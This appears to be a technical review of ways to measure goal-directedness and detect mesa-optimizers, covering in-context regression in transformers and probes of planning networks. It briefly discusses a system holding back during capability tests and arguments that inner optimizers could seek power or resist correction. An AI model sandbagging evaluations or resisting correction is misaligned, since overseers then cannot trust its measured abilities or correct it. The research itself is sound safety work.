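*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to rank systems that reach different outcomes with different probabilities. Suppose there are eight outcomes, equally likely by default. System A reaches the best or the third best, each half the time. System B reaches the second best 90% of the time and otherwise the fourth best. A averages 2.2 bits of optimisation and B averages 1.9. But if the top four outcomes have utilities of 10, 9, 1 and 0, A's average utility is 5.5 and B's is 8.1. The ordering also ranks states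 at a single moment, so the observer must choose when to measure. A system that accepts a setback now for a gain later will score badly if measured too early.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to bring in utilities by asking what share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as x. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 2, the best outcome has a share of 2/3, which makes 0.58 bits. Now add an outcome that has a utility of −1,000 and never happens. The share falls to about 1/3 and the score rises to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the system has changed. (According to the post, an outcome like this can make the score arbitrarily low. In fact the score approaches Yudkowsky's original number of bits, here log₂ 3.)

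### Counting policies instead of outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, applies the same idea to policies. Let V(π) be the average utility of policy π over the worlds it might face, according to a utility function U. Kosoy's measure is

g(π, U) = −log₂ P(V(π′) ≥ V(π))

where π′ is a random policy from a distribution that favours short programs. If one random policy in a thousand does at least as well as π, then g is about 10 bits. Random outcomes cause no difficulty, because V is an average. The measure also deals with the two buttons. Pressing a nearby button is a simple thing to do, so a fair share of random policies will do it, and the policy gets few bits however good the result is.

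Kosoy also uses g to infer the objective, giving each utility function U a weight of 2^(g − K(U)), where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. Suppose the shortest program for a policy is 100 bits long. An objective that rewards only what the policy does, like the bottle cap's, has to contain the policy, so it is also about 100 bits long. A random draw produces the policy itself with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so g under that objective can't be much more than 100, and the weight is about 1 at most. If only one random policy in 2⁵⁰ does as well as this one under a 20-bit objective, that objective gets a weight of 2³⁰.

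This excludes the useless objectives behind Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, but only by assuming that systems tend to be good at what they want. The assumption fails in the cases that matter most here. The blind system from the previous section always goes left even though its objective favours right, so the measure puts the weight on objectives that favour left. An earlier version of Kosoy's measure lets the observer attribute unlikely beliefs to a system, with a penalty in bits. One could then describe the cleaning robot as wanting less stuff and falsely believing that cleaning destroys dirt. But "wants a clean room" fits equally well and needs no false belief, so it will usually score better. In practice, the measure is also limited because no algorithm can compute K(U) in general.

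Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose something easier to estimate. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random and take a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is to draw the policy itself at random. The goal-directedness of π is

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

For example, suppose a patient agent can either stay where it is forever or go through a junction to one of three other rooms and stay there. A random policy stays put half the time and goes to each room a sixth of the time. With random rewards for the four places, each is best a quarter of the time. The ratio is therefore (1/4)/(1/2), or 0.5, for staying put and (1/4)/(1/6), or 1.5, for going to any particular room.

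Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 random environments with ten states each. As the example would suggest, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state. Their measure tests only whether a policy looks like the product of some objective, and doesn't identify that objective. It also tends to give imperfect optimisers low scores, because a policy halfway between random and optimal will rarely appear among the near-optimal ones. Such a policy's score therefore depends on how close to optimal a policy must be to count as "near".

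### Convergence despite disturbance

Yudkowsky's measure is based on where a system ends up. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if it is disturbed along the way. A team of builders with a blueprint and materials is one example, because they will rebuild a wall if someone knocks it down. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

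The definition applies to the whole system, including whatever is being optimised. It excludes the bottle cap because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint rejects the question of whether Filan's liver is an optimiser. A person earning money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system, and in general there's no fact about which part of it does the optimising.

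Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point, but a barrier will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. To apply the definition, an observer must be able to disturb the system and must decide what counts as its state. The observer doesn't need to know any preferences, and applying the definition yields a target set.

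One of Flint's examples shows how a target set falls short of an objective. A short program finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², starting from 1. If someone overwrites the current estimate with 1.8, the program still converges to 1.414. If the new value is −1, it settles at −1.414, where the function is also zero, although Flint suggests that it would recover from any value. We could say that the target set contains both numbers, or that it contains only the positive one and −1 lies outside the basin. The program's behaviour fits both descriptions, though a programmer who wants the positive root would call −1.414 a mistake. Similarly, if a maze-solver often gets stuck in dead ends, its target set may have to include them. The set doesn't rank its members, so the dead ends would count equally with the exit.

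*Defining optimization* discusses two related difficulties. Any outcome can count as its own trivial target, like the bottle cap's objective, and most definitions include very simple systems that merely settle down, although people usually reserve the word "optimisation" for something surprising. Flint accepts the simple systems as weak cases. He also proposes a property called retargetability, which a system has if a tiny change would make it converge on a different target. Flipping one value in the robot's memory might make it push the ball uphill, whereas no tiny change would make a ball on its own roll uphill. Retargetability is close to Wentworth's idea that a general search can accept new objectives, but testing for it requires changing the system's internals.

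A network that processes its input in a single pass fits the definition awkwardly. Flint says a network that recognises faces this way is not an optimizing system. A network that planned a route through a maze in one pass might have no intermediate estimate that could recover from a disturbance. The network and the maze together could still form an optimizing system if the network found its way back after someone moved it.

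### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Yudkowsky adopts a version of it in his 2008 post. He requires that naming a system's goal and its power shorten the description of what it does, and that no simpler description work as well. "The coin wants to land heads" fails this test because "the coin always lands heads" is simpler and describes the behaviour just as well.

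*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, turns the stance into a calculation. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, it uses Bayes's rule to compare the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is just a device. Under the agent hypothesis, the system has a utility function and takes the best action except on a fraction ε of occasions, when it acts at random. Simpler utility functions have a higher prior probability.

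Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right ten times and goes towards a piece of cheese eight times. An agent that wants cheese but moves at random 20% of the time (ε = 0.2) would go towards it 90% of the time, since half of its random moves are also correct. The observed sequence is then 4.4 times as probable as it would be for a device that tosses a coin. An observer who started with even odds would now assign an 82% probability to the mouse being an agent. But a device that follows the rule "move towards the smell" could make the sequence just as probable as the agent does, and if the observer allows for such a device, the conclusion depends mainly on the prior probabilities.

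The method produces probabilities for utility functions as well as for agency, so it returns an objective. It also allows for mistakes, as long as they are random and a serious mistake is as likely as a minor one. According to Xu and Rivera, Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small gridworlds.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, without setting up a rival hypothesis about devices. The observer first draws up a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others, and picks out the decisions and a utility function U. For every level of average utility that some policy could reach, the observer then finds the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible. This covers incompetent agents as well as perfect ones and assumes nothing about them beyond their level of success. For a single decision,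 these policies are exactly the softmax choosers, one for each value of β. The maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG(π, U) = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here d is the action that π takes in situation s, n is the number of available actions, and π_β is the softmax chooser. The formula compares the best softmax prediction with a uniform guess. If there are several decisions, one adds up their terms, and each softmax choice takes future rewards into account.

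In their example, cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and getting it is worth 1 while missing it is worth −1. A mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

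Doubling or reversing every utility doesn't change the score, because β can adjust to compensate. A mouse that always avoids the cheese therefore also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than random. A system that can't affect the utility at all scores zero.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer takes the highest MEG over a class of functions, such as all functions of some target variable. If the target is whether the mouse gets cheese, the observer only has to consider whether the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese or is indifferent. The best-fitting function serves as an inferred objective. The table gives results for several mice, using both this target and the mouse's final position.

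| Mouse | MEG for getting cheese | MEG for final position |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left might like the left-hand side, or it might want cheese but never consider going right. Its MEG for cheese is zero in both cases, so an agent can have a goal and still score zero for it if it never considers some of its options.

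MEG also doesn't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose the cheese has ten equally common smells, and a mouse goes the wrong way for exactly two of them. Its MEG for cheese is 0.19, the same as if it went wrong at random a fifth of the time. If the target variables include the smell, the score rises to 0.69, because the mouse's behaviour then perfectly fits a utility function that favours cheese with eight of the smells and avoids cheese with the other two. One can't simply forbid such targets because, as MacDermott and colleagues note, an agent that follows instructions looks goal-directed only if the instruction is among the target variables.

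*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves a theorem about instrumental goals. If decisions can affect a variable T only through other variables S, the system must be at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. An agent that cares about next week will therefore look goal-directed about tomorrow. This helps detection because an observer needn't wait a week, but it also means MEG doesn't separate means from ends.

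MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. Under the true reward function, the optimal policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness, while a policy that took random actions 10% of the time scored 2.4. The drop is probably so steep because a softmax policy rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward, whereas this policy was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the second policy scored 26.1. So an imperfect optimiser can look barely goal-directed under its real objective and strongly goal-directed under another one, if its mistakes are of a different kind from those built into the measure.

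Even for optimal policies, the best-fitting objective can be the wrong one. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true reward fell to 18.9, since more policies do well on an easier goal. The score with a free choice of utility function was 35.4. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the function it was optimal for. (With a single goal square, the free choice scored 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. The algorithm can get stuck, so it guarantees only a lower bound.)

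### When failure is due to inability

An 80% success rate can have different causes. One mouse always heads for where it thinks the cheese is, but its sense of smell is right only 80% of the time. Another always smells where the cheese is but wanders off on every fifth trial. Both have a MEG of 0.19, although the first seems fully committed to reaching the cheese.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the method first estimates a system's capabilities in controlled environments and then works out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities. The observer compares this with what the system actually does. A simple way to express the comparison is

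(actual score − random score) / (best score with its capabilities − random score)

This ratio is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1 for the mouse with the weak nose and (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 for the mouse that wanders off.

This is an improvement for approximate optimisers because a system no longer has to be skilful to count as goal-directed. But it takes the goal as given, so it measures how fully a system pursues that goal and doesn't reveal what else the system might be pursuing. The result also depends on what counts as a capability. If never considering the right-hand side is an inability, the mouse that always goes left is doing its best to get cheese. If every failure is an inability, every system scores 1. The capability tests must also show what the system can really do, because a system that held back during them would lower the denominator and look more goal-directed than it is.

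### Whether the measures depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because the result reflects how well a system fits whatever formal model the observer has chosen. Some of their objections concern special cases, such as a grid with no cheese, where every policy is equally good at getting cheese and so walking at random counts as optimal. They conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition is too permissive. But every policy has a MEG of zero in this case, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and zero seems right.

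Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or merely to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and past behaviour may fit the goal both with and without it. They also object to modelling a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable.

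They think looking inside a system doesn't avoid the problem, because different internals can implement the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier couldn't tell from the raw weights which task a network had learnt. This is weak evidence, because one can usually reorder the units in a network's hidden layer without changing what it computes, which makes raw weights a poor place to look for a shared pattern. Xu and Rivera had used activations, the values a network computes as it runs, and their classifier could distinguish language models trained on sparse signals from those trained on dense ones, even on a second dataset.

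The best reply to the main objection is that a measurement can depend on a choice and still be objective once someone has made the choice. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it relative to the train or the ground, but each speed is a fact. Similarly, the mouse that always goes left has a MEG of zero for cheese and 0.69 for position. These figures don't conflict, and no utility function defined on getting cheese would give that mouse a MEG above zero. Researchers can also settle many questions about granularity by experiment, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese. MacDermott and colleagues recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't rule out a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject this practical view, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures where those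 assumptions are reasonable.

The objection still rules out using these measures to rank all systems on a single scale of goal-directedness. If the target variables are the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so the MEG of a language model with respect to the text it writes would reveal very little. An observer who leaves out the variable that the system optimises may find no goal. MEG can also change with the situation, because it averages over the states that the policy visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move can visit different states afterwards and get very different scores.

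### An ideal agent as the yardstick

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, offers a way of detecting mesa-optimizers by comparing them with an ideal agent. The ideal agent minimises

A = α L(curiosity) + β L(empowerment) + γ L(mesa)

The curiosity term measures how badly the agent predicts what happens. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's next few actions could carry about its later sensor readings, so it is high when the agent has many options with predictable results. The third term represents the goals of any mesa-optimizers inside the system. To measure agency, one finds the reward function that a system behaves as if it were maximising and calculates its STARC distance from the ideal agent's. A small distance indicates a mesa-optimizer.

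The formula conflicts with Kapelko's explanation of it. Kapelko describes empowerment as something an agent tries to increase, but the formula adds it to a quantity the agent minimises, so the agent would reduce its own control unless β is negative. Kapelko also introduces curiosity as a reward for prediction errors, which would lead an agent to seek them out, but then includes the errors as a loss.

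Kapelko also claims that A is smooth and convex, which would make it easy to optimise, and that agency is therefore likely to emerge in large models. Kapelko claims to have shown convexity but gives no argument for it. The argument for smoothness tries to handle the maximum in the definition of empowerment with a theorem about "maximal functions", which are averages over neighbourhoods of a point and are unrelated to choosing the best of several options. The maximum of two smooth functions can have a corner. For example, the maximum of x and −x is |x|, which has a corner at 0.

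Kapelko then estimates that a network with 20 layers and 10 billion parameters could approximate A to within 10⁻³⁶⁰. This figure comes from a lower bound on the size a network needs for a given precision, so it limits how precise such a network could be. It doesn't show that any network reaches that limit, or that training would find one that does. Kapelko reports no experiments with trained networks and concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

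Even with a corrected formula, the distance would compare systems' goals and ignore how they choose actions, so it would not measure optimisation. A network that searched thoroughly, but only for red objects, could be far from the ideal agent, while a set of fixed rules that happened to favour exploration and control could be close to it. The method also requires a reward function that makes the system's behaviour optimal. For an approximate optimiser, such a function has to treat the system's mistakes as part of its goal.

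## In-context regression, where the inner objective can be written down

For some small transformers, researchers can study more than behaviour. They can write down a set of candidates, an objective and an output map, and compare the trained weights with an algorithm built from these parts. These transformers do in-context learning, which means they learn a task from examples in the input while their weights stay fixed. A language model does this when it sees three English words with their French translations and then translates a fourth. Most of the experiments use numbers instead. The input is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) followed by a new x, the query, and the network has to predict the matching y.

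### The parts of the equation

Suppose that y = w·x in every pair, where w is unknown and changes from one input to the next. A sensible method is to fit w to the examples and multiply it by the query. In the equation for an exact mesa-optimizer, the search space Σ is then the set of all possible w, the output map φ multiplies the selected w by the query, and the objective gₓ(w) is minus the squared error on the examples:

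L(w) = (1/2N) × the sum over i of (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here w belongs to a small linear model that exists only while the network processes the input, so it is not one of the network's trained weights.

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), L(w) is 1.25(w − 2)². The best candidate is w = 2, so for a query of 3 an exact optimizer outputs 6. We can also write the objective in terms of outputs. An output o corresponds to the candidate w = o/3, so its score is −1.25(o/3 − 2)², or about −0.14(o − 6)². If the correct answer is 6 and training penalises (o − 6)², the mesa-objective and the base objective rank all outputs in the same order. With noisy examples, the best fit would usually differ from the true w, and the two rankings would differ slightly.

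Gradient descent approaches the best candidate in steps. The slope of L is 2.5(w − 2), so with a step size of 0.1 each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance. If w starts at 0, it reaches 0.5 after one step, 0.875 after two and about 1.89 after ten. After one step, the prediction for a query of 3 is only 1.5.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can carry out such a step. They put each example into one token (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the query input into a token (x_q, 0). An attention layer multiplies every token by learned matrices to get its key, value and query vectors. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, weights the values by the results, and adds their sum to the token. Standard attention passes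 the dot products through a softmax before using them as weights, but the derivation needs linear attention, which leaves the softmax out.

Choose the matrices so that the key and query of a token are its x, the value is −y, and the layer multiplies the weighted sum by η/N, where η is a step size. The second entry of the query token then changes from 0 to

−(η/N) × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q)

and a final multiplication by −1 turns this into the prediction.

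Now take one gradient step on L from w = 0. The gradient there is −(1/N) times the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so the step leads to

w₁ = (η/N) × the sum of yᵢxᵢ

The prediction w₁·x_q is exactly what the layer computes. In the example it is 0.05 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 1.5.

The layer never stores w₁. An experimenter can recover it by varying the query and watching the prediction, but would not find an activation equal to 0.5. The layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each y by y − w₁x, so the targets 2 and 4 become the remaining errors, 1.5 and 3. A second identical layer fits these errors and adds 0.375 to w, which gives 0.875, the same as two gradient steps.

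### One answer, several objectives

A single step doesn't determine the objective, even when every part has been named. The comparison below is original to this report but relies on a standard fact about gradient descent.

Judged by squared error, w = 0.5 is a poor choice, because it reduces the error only from 5 to about 2.8 when 0 was possible. But a gradient step exactly minimises a different objective, which replaces L with its tangent line at the starting point and adds a penalty of w²/(2η) for moving away from that point. In the example, the tangent line is 5 − 5w and the penalty is 5w². Leaving out the constant, their sum is 5w² − 5w, which has its minimum at w = 0.5.

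This works on every input. Take the examples (4, 8) and (5, 10), for which the best w is again 2. One step of size 0.1 now overshoots to 4.1, which has a larger squared error than the starting point. The new objective is 5w² − 41w, and its minimum is at 4.1. So one can describe the layer either as an unreliable minimiser of squared error that sometimes increases the error, or as a perfect minimiser of a different objective. Both descriptions fit the same computation, as with the pruned search, although here there is no dispute about what Σ contains.

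Testing more inputs does exclude some rival objectives. Squared error plus a fixed penalty of 3.75w² is also minimised at w = 0.5 for the original examples. For (4, 8) and (5, 10) it is minimised at about w = 1.46, so it doesn't describe the layer.

A published alternative comes from von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*. They derive linear attention from gradient descent on a loss from the theory of Hopfield networks, an older model of memory. For each example, this loss is minus the product of the target and the prediction. Averaged over the two original examples, it is −5w, which is the tangent line again without its constant. The three objectives agree about the first step and disagree about what more steps would do:

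| Objective, minimised by gradient descent from 0 with step size 0.1 | w after 1 step | w after 10 steps | w in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 1.89 | 2 |
| Tangent line plus penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hopfield loss | 0.5 | 5 | grows for ever |

To choose between them, we need to know what the system would do with more computation.

### What small trained networks learned

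A layer that can take a gradient step might still learn to do something else. In their 2022 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks with ten examples, ten input dimensions and a new random w for each task. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two made almost identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. When the inputs were larger than those used in training, both methods' predictions got worse in the same way, as the overshooting example would suggest.

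They also applied the trained layer many times in a row, although it had learned to work in one pass. Both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged with full updates, but steadily reduced the loss over 50 repetitions when each update was scaled down to 75%. This is good evidence for squared error over the Hopfield loss and over a penalty for moving away from 0. It can't exclude a penalty for moving away from wherever the last step ended, because minimising with that penalty at every step is the same as gradient descent.

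*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that when a single layer of linear attention reaches the lowest possible training loss on random linear regression tasks, it implements one step of gradient descent. One step solves the regression poorly, but it is the best program the layer can run, much as in Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. In the 2022 experiments, a five-layer network closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step, so that one step size suits all directions. The match required tuning only ten numbers, a step size and a transformation strength for each layer. Restoring parts of the standard transformer weakened the match. A single attention unit with a softmax couldn't match one step of gradient descent, though two units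 came closer by cancelling most of each other's distortion.

These networks had been trained on regression itself. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. Each vector was a fixed matrix times the previous one, plus noise, and every sequence had its own matrix. The researchers called the squared error on the sequence so far the "mesa-objective". One-layer networks again learned a nearly exact gradient step. In six-layer networks, the 3,200 parameters of each attention unit could be replaced by 16 numbers with almost no loss in performance.

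The evidence is less direct for full seven-layer transformers with softmax. Their errors fell with sequence length almost exactly as the errors of a constructed algorithm did after seven steps. The researchers had tuned that algorithm's settings to perform well, not to match the transformers. Simple readouts of the activations also predicted the next vector better with each layer. Both findings fit gradual optimisation, but other algorithms whose predictions improve from layer to layer could produce similar curves.

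The same transformers could solve regression tasks presented as a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, but not optimally. They had learned to treat every vector as the target for the one before it, so they also paired y₁ with x₂. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, this adds the false example (2, 2) to the two real ones, and the best-fit slope drops from 2 to 14/9, or about 1.56. A perfect optimiser of the learned objective would give the same answer, because that objective is wrong for the new task, but someone who knew only the regression task would take the error for poor optimisation. Performance improved considerably when the researchers trained a separator token and placed it between the pairs.

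### When training leads to this algorithm

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied how one layer of linear attention trains on sequences in which each coordinate of a vector rotates by a fixed angle at every step and so keeps its size. They proved that if the coordinates of the first vector are independent with mean zero, and training starts from suitably simple weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to a layer that takes one gradient step on squared error. If every sequence starts from the same vector of ones, the layer generally learns something else, which simulations suggest is a gradient step with a correction for the shape of the loss.

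A layer that has converged to this algorithm can still predict poorly. When the first vector comes from a normal distribution, the trained layer's prediction is on average one fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence. For a coordinate of size r in a long sequence, one step of size s gives a prediction of sr² times the correct value. Training minimises the average of r²(1 − sr²)², which gives s = E[r⁴]/E[r⁶], or 1/(5σ²) for a normal distribution with variance σ². Since r² averages σ², the prediction averages one fifth of the correct value. Large coordinates dominate the training loss, so the step size suits them and is far too small for the rest.

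If the first vector instead has a single non-zero coordinate, always of the same size, the layer predicts correctly in long sequences. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so how approximate it is depends on the data as well as the network.

### Doubts about pretrained language models

None of this shows that large language models learn in context by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea on LLaMA-7B. They put up to eight examples of a task, such as sorting news stories by topic, in the model's input. They then removed the examples from the input and used them to fine-tune either the whole model or one layer by gradient descent. The two methods produced clearly different probabilities for the next word, and learning from the input was usually more accurate. On the news task, fine-tuning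 reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512.

Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't matter, but changing the order affected LLaMA-7B's output a good deal. Shen and colleagues also noted that the 2022 construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are much denser.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against the idea that some part of the model fits a small linear model to features it has computed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the possible parts. The argument from zeros is also weak, because the construction constrains only certain products of matrices, and dense matrices can have a sparse product. Sensitivity to order doesn't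 rule out every version of the algorithm either. In a language model, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the errors that remain after several gradient-step layers can depend on the order of the examples.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. It also describes Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of two kinds of attention unit in several language models. In the larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, units whose output represents which task the examples illustrate. A model that recognises a familiar task in this way needn't fit anything to the examples.

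### Layers built to solve the regression

If transformers approximate least squares over many layers, a layer that solves it exactly should help them. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. It treats the keys as inputs and the values as targets, and finds the linear map that minimises the total squared error on everything so far plus a small penalty on the map's size. In one dimension with no penalty, it divides the sum of yᵢxᵢ by the sum of xᵢ², which gives 10/5 = 2 for the original examples. Linear attention computes the first sum but does not divide by the second. On the synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers.

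The original layer had to process a sequence one token at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* solves the same kind of problem with conjugate gradients, a method that approaches the solution in steps and lets the layer process many tokens in parallel. Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion parameters using this layer. Averaged over six collections of text, the largest MesaNet had a perplexity of 13.79 (lower means better prediction), compared with 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, a similar network that takes one gradient step per token. MesaNet roughly matched a standard transformer on perplexity, but it scored 41.8% on tests of recalling facts from the input, while the transformer scored 52.3%.

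Unlike most trained networks, MesaNet lets an engineer adjust the number of solver steps without changing the weights, so it makes sense to ask what the network would do with more steps. With no steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with gates that control forgetting. The models were trained with 30 steps, and reducing this number in every layer made predictions worse, especially late in a sequence. When each calculation could stop once its error was small enough, the network performed as well as with 30 steps while using about nine on average.

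However, MesaNet is only partly a learned optimizer, because people designed the search and training chose the keys and values, which determine what each layer fits. In a language model, one can write down the objective of every mesa-layer and still not know what its inputs and targets represent.

Other layers fall between linear attention and the exact solution. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives many existing designs from a single regression objective by varying how the layer minimises it. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) proves that linear attention and DeltaNet, the version of Gated DeltaNet without forgetting, both give the exact least-squares answer when they receive the same full correction for the shape of the loss. Without the correction, on the original examples and with a step of 0.05 per example, linear attention reaches 0.5 and DeltaNet reaches 0.48, because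 DeltaNet accounts for what it learned from the first example before it uses the second. A partial correction that needs less computation improved language models with up to a billion parameters, but the two designs give different answers with it. The objective alone determines the answer only when the optimiser is exact, so a description of an approximate optimiser has to include its method.

Two papers from October 2026 extend the mesa-layer's mathematics. *Depth Memory* applies the exact least-squares update across the layers of a network instead of along the input, so that each layer contributes one example. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* applies the update to training. A linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as linear attention over its training data, and replacing that attention with a mesa-layer gives a faster training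 algorithm. The same formulas can therefore describe both a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer.

### When the written objective doesn't explain the behaviour

Writing an objective into a layer doesn't guarantee that the network uses it as intended. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) studies layers that contain a small network and update it by gradient descent as they read the input. The usual explanation is that these updates store associations between keys and values. When Liu and colleagues reversed the updates, so that they increased the inner loss, and retrained the models from scratch, a language model's perplexity improved slightly from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

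The rest of the network can compensate for the reversal. In the regression example, if an earlier part of the network supplies −y instead of y, climbing the Hopfield loss gives the same answer as descending it did before. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair in a working system, with both the planner and the objective reversed. So even with the source code, we may be unable to tell whether a low or a high inner loss helps the network. The mesa-layer is harder to reverse, because squared error has a minimum but no maximum.

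Liu and colleagues also found that adding update steps after training lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. This is weaker evidence, since the models had adapted to a particular number of steps. The same caution applies to MesaNet's losses when it runs with fewer steps than in training.

### Fitting data and pursuing consequences

A common objection is that none of these networks is the kind of optimizer that worries people. Their inner objective is the squared error of a linear model on some data. It doesn't score actions by their effects on the world, so the usual arguments that an optimizer would seek power or resist correction don't apply.

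The objection is right about danger, but the 2019 definition of an optimizer doesn't require an objective about the world. It does require an explicitly represented objective, and it is doubtful that linear attention has one. The layer contains a formula that happens to give the gradient of squared error. It has no general procedure for finding gradients, and no separate description of the goal that someone could change to switch it to absolute error. It meets Wentworth's standard, that a search can accept new objectives, only in a narrow sense, because new examples change the best w but not the measure of error. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that it is hard to define mathematically what it would mean to learn gradient descent for general functions.

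In small networks, training on in-context regression does produce an internal optimisation algorithm, and for one-layer networks there are proofs of when this happens. This answers one argument against mesa-optimizers, that training would never find such an elaborate structure. Regression can't settle whether training also produces systems that optimise for consequences, because a fitted line has no effect on the examples.

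## What has been found inside networks that plan

To find out whether training produces networks that plan, researchers have looked inside networks that play Sokoban and chess, and language models that write rhymes or cross a grid. They mostly use two methods. The first is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The second method tests whether the network uses the information, by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

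### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid, pushing four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the rules. The network has three layers with memory, and it makes three passes through all of them, called "ticks", before each move.

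Researchers trained probes on a network that plays a box-pushing game. For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it, or that these events will never happen. Probes that read the network's memory of a single square did far better than probes that read the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a blocked route disappears and a longer one replaces it.

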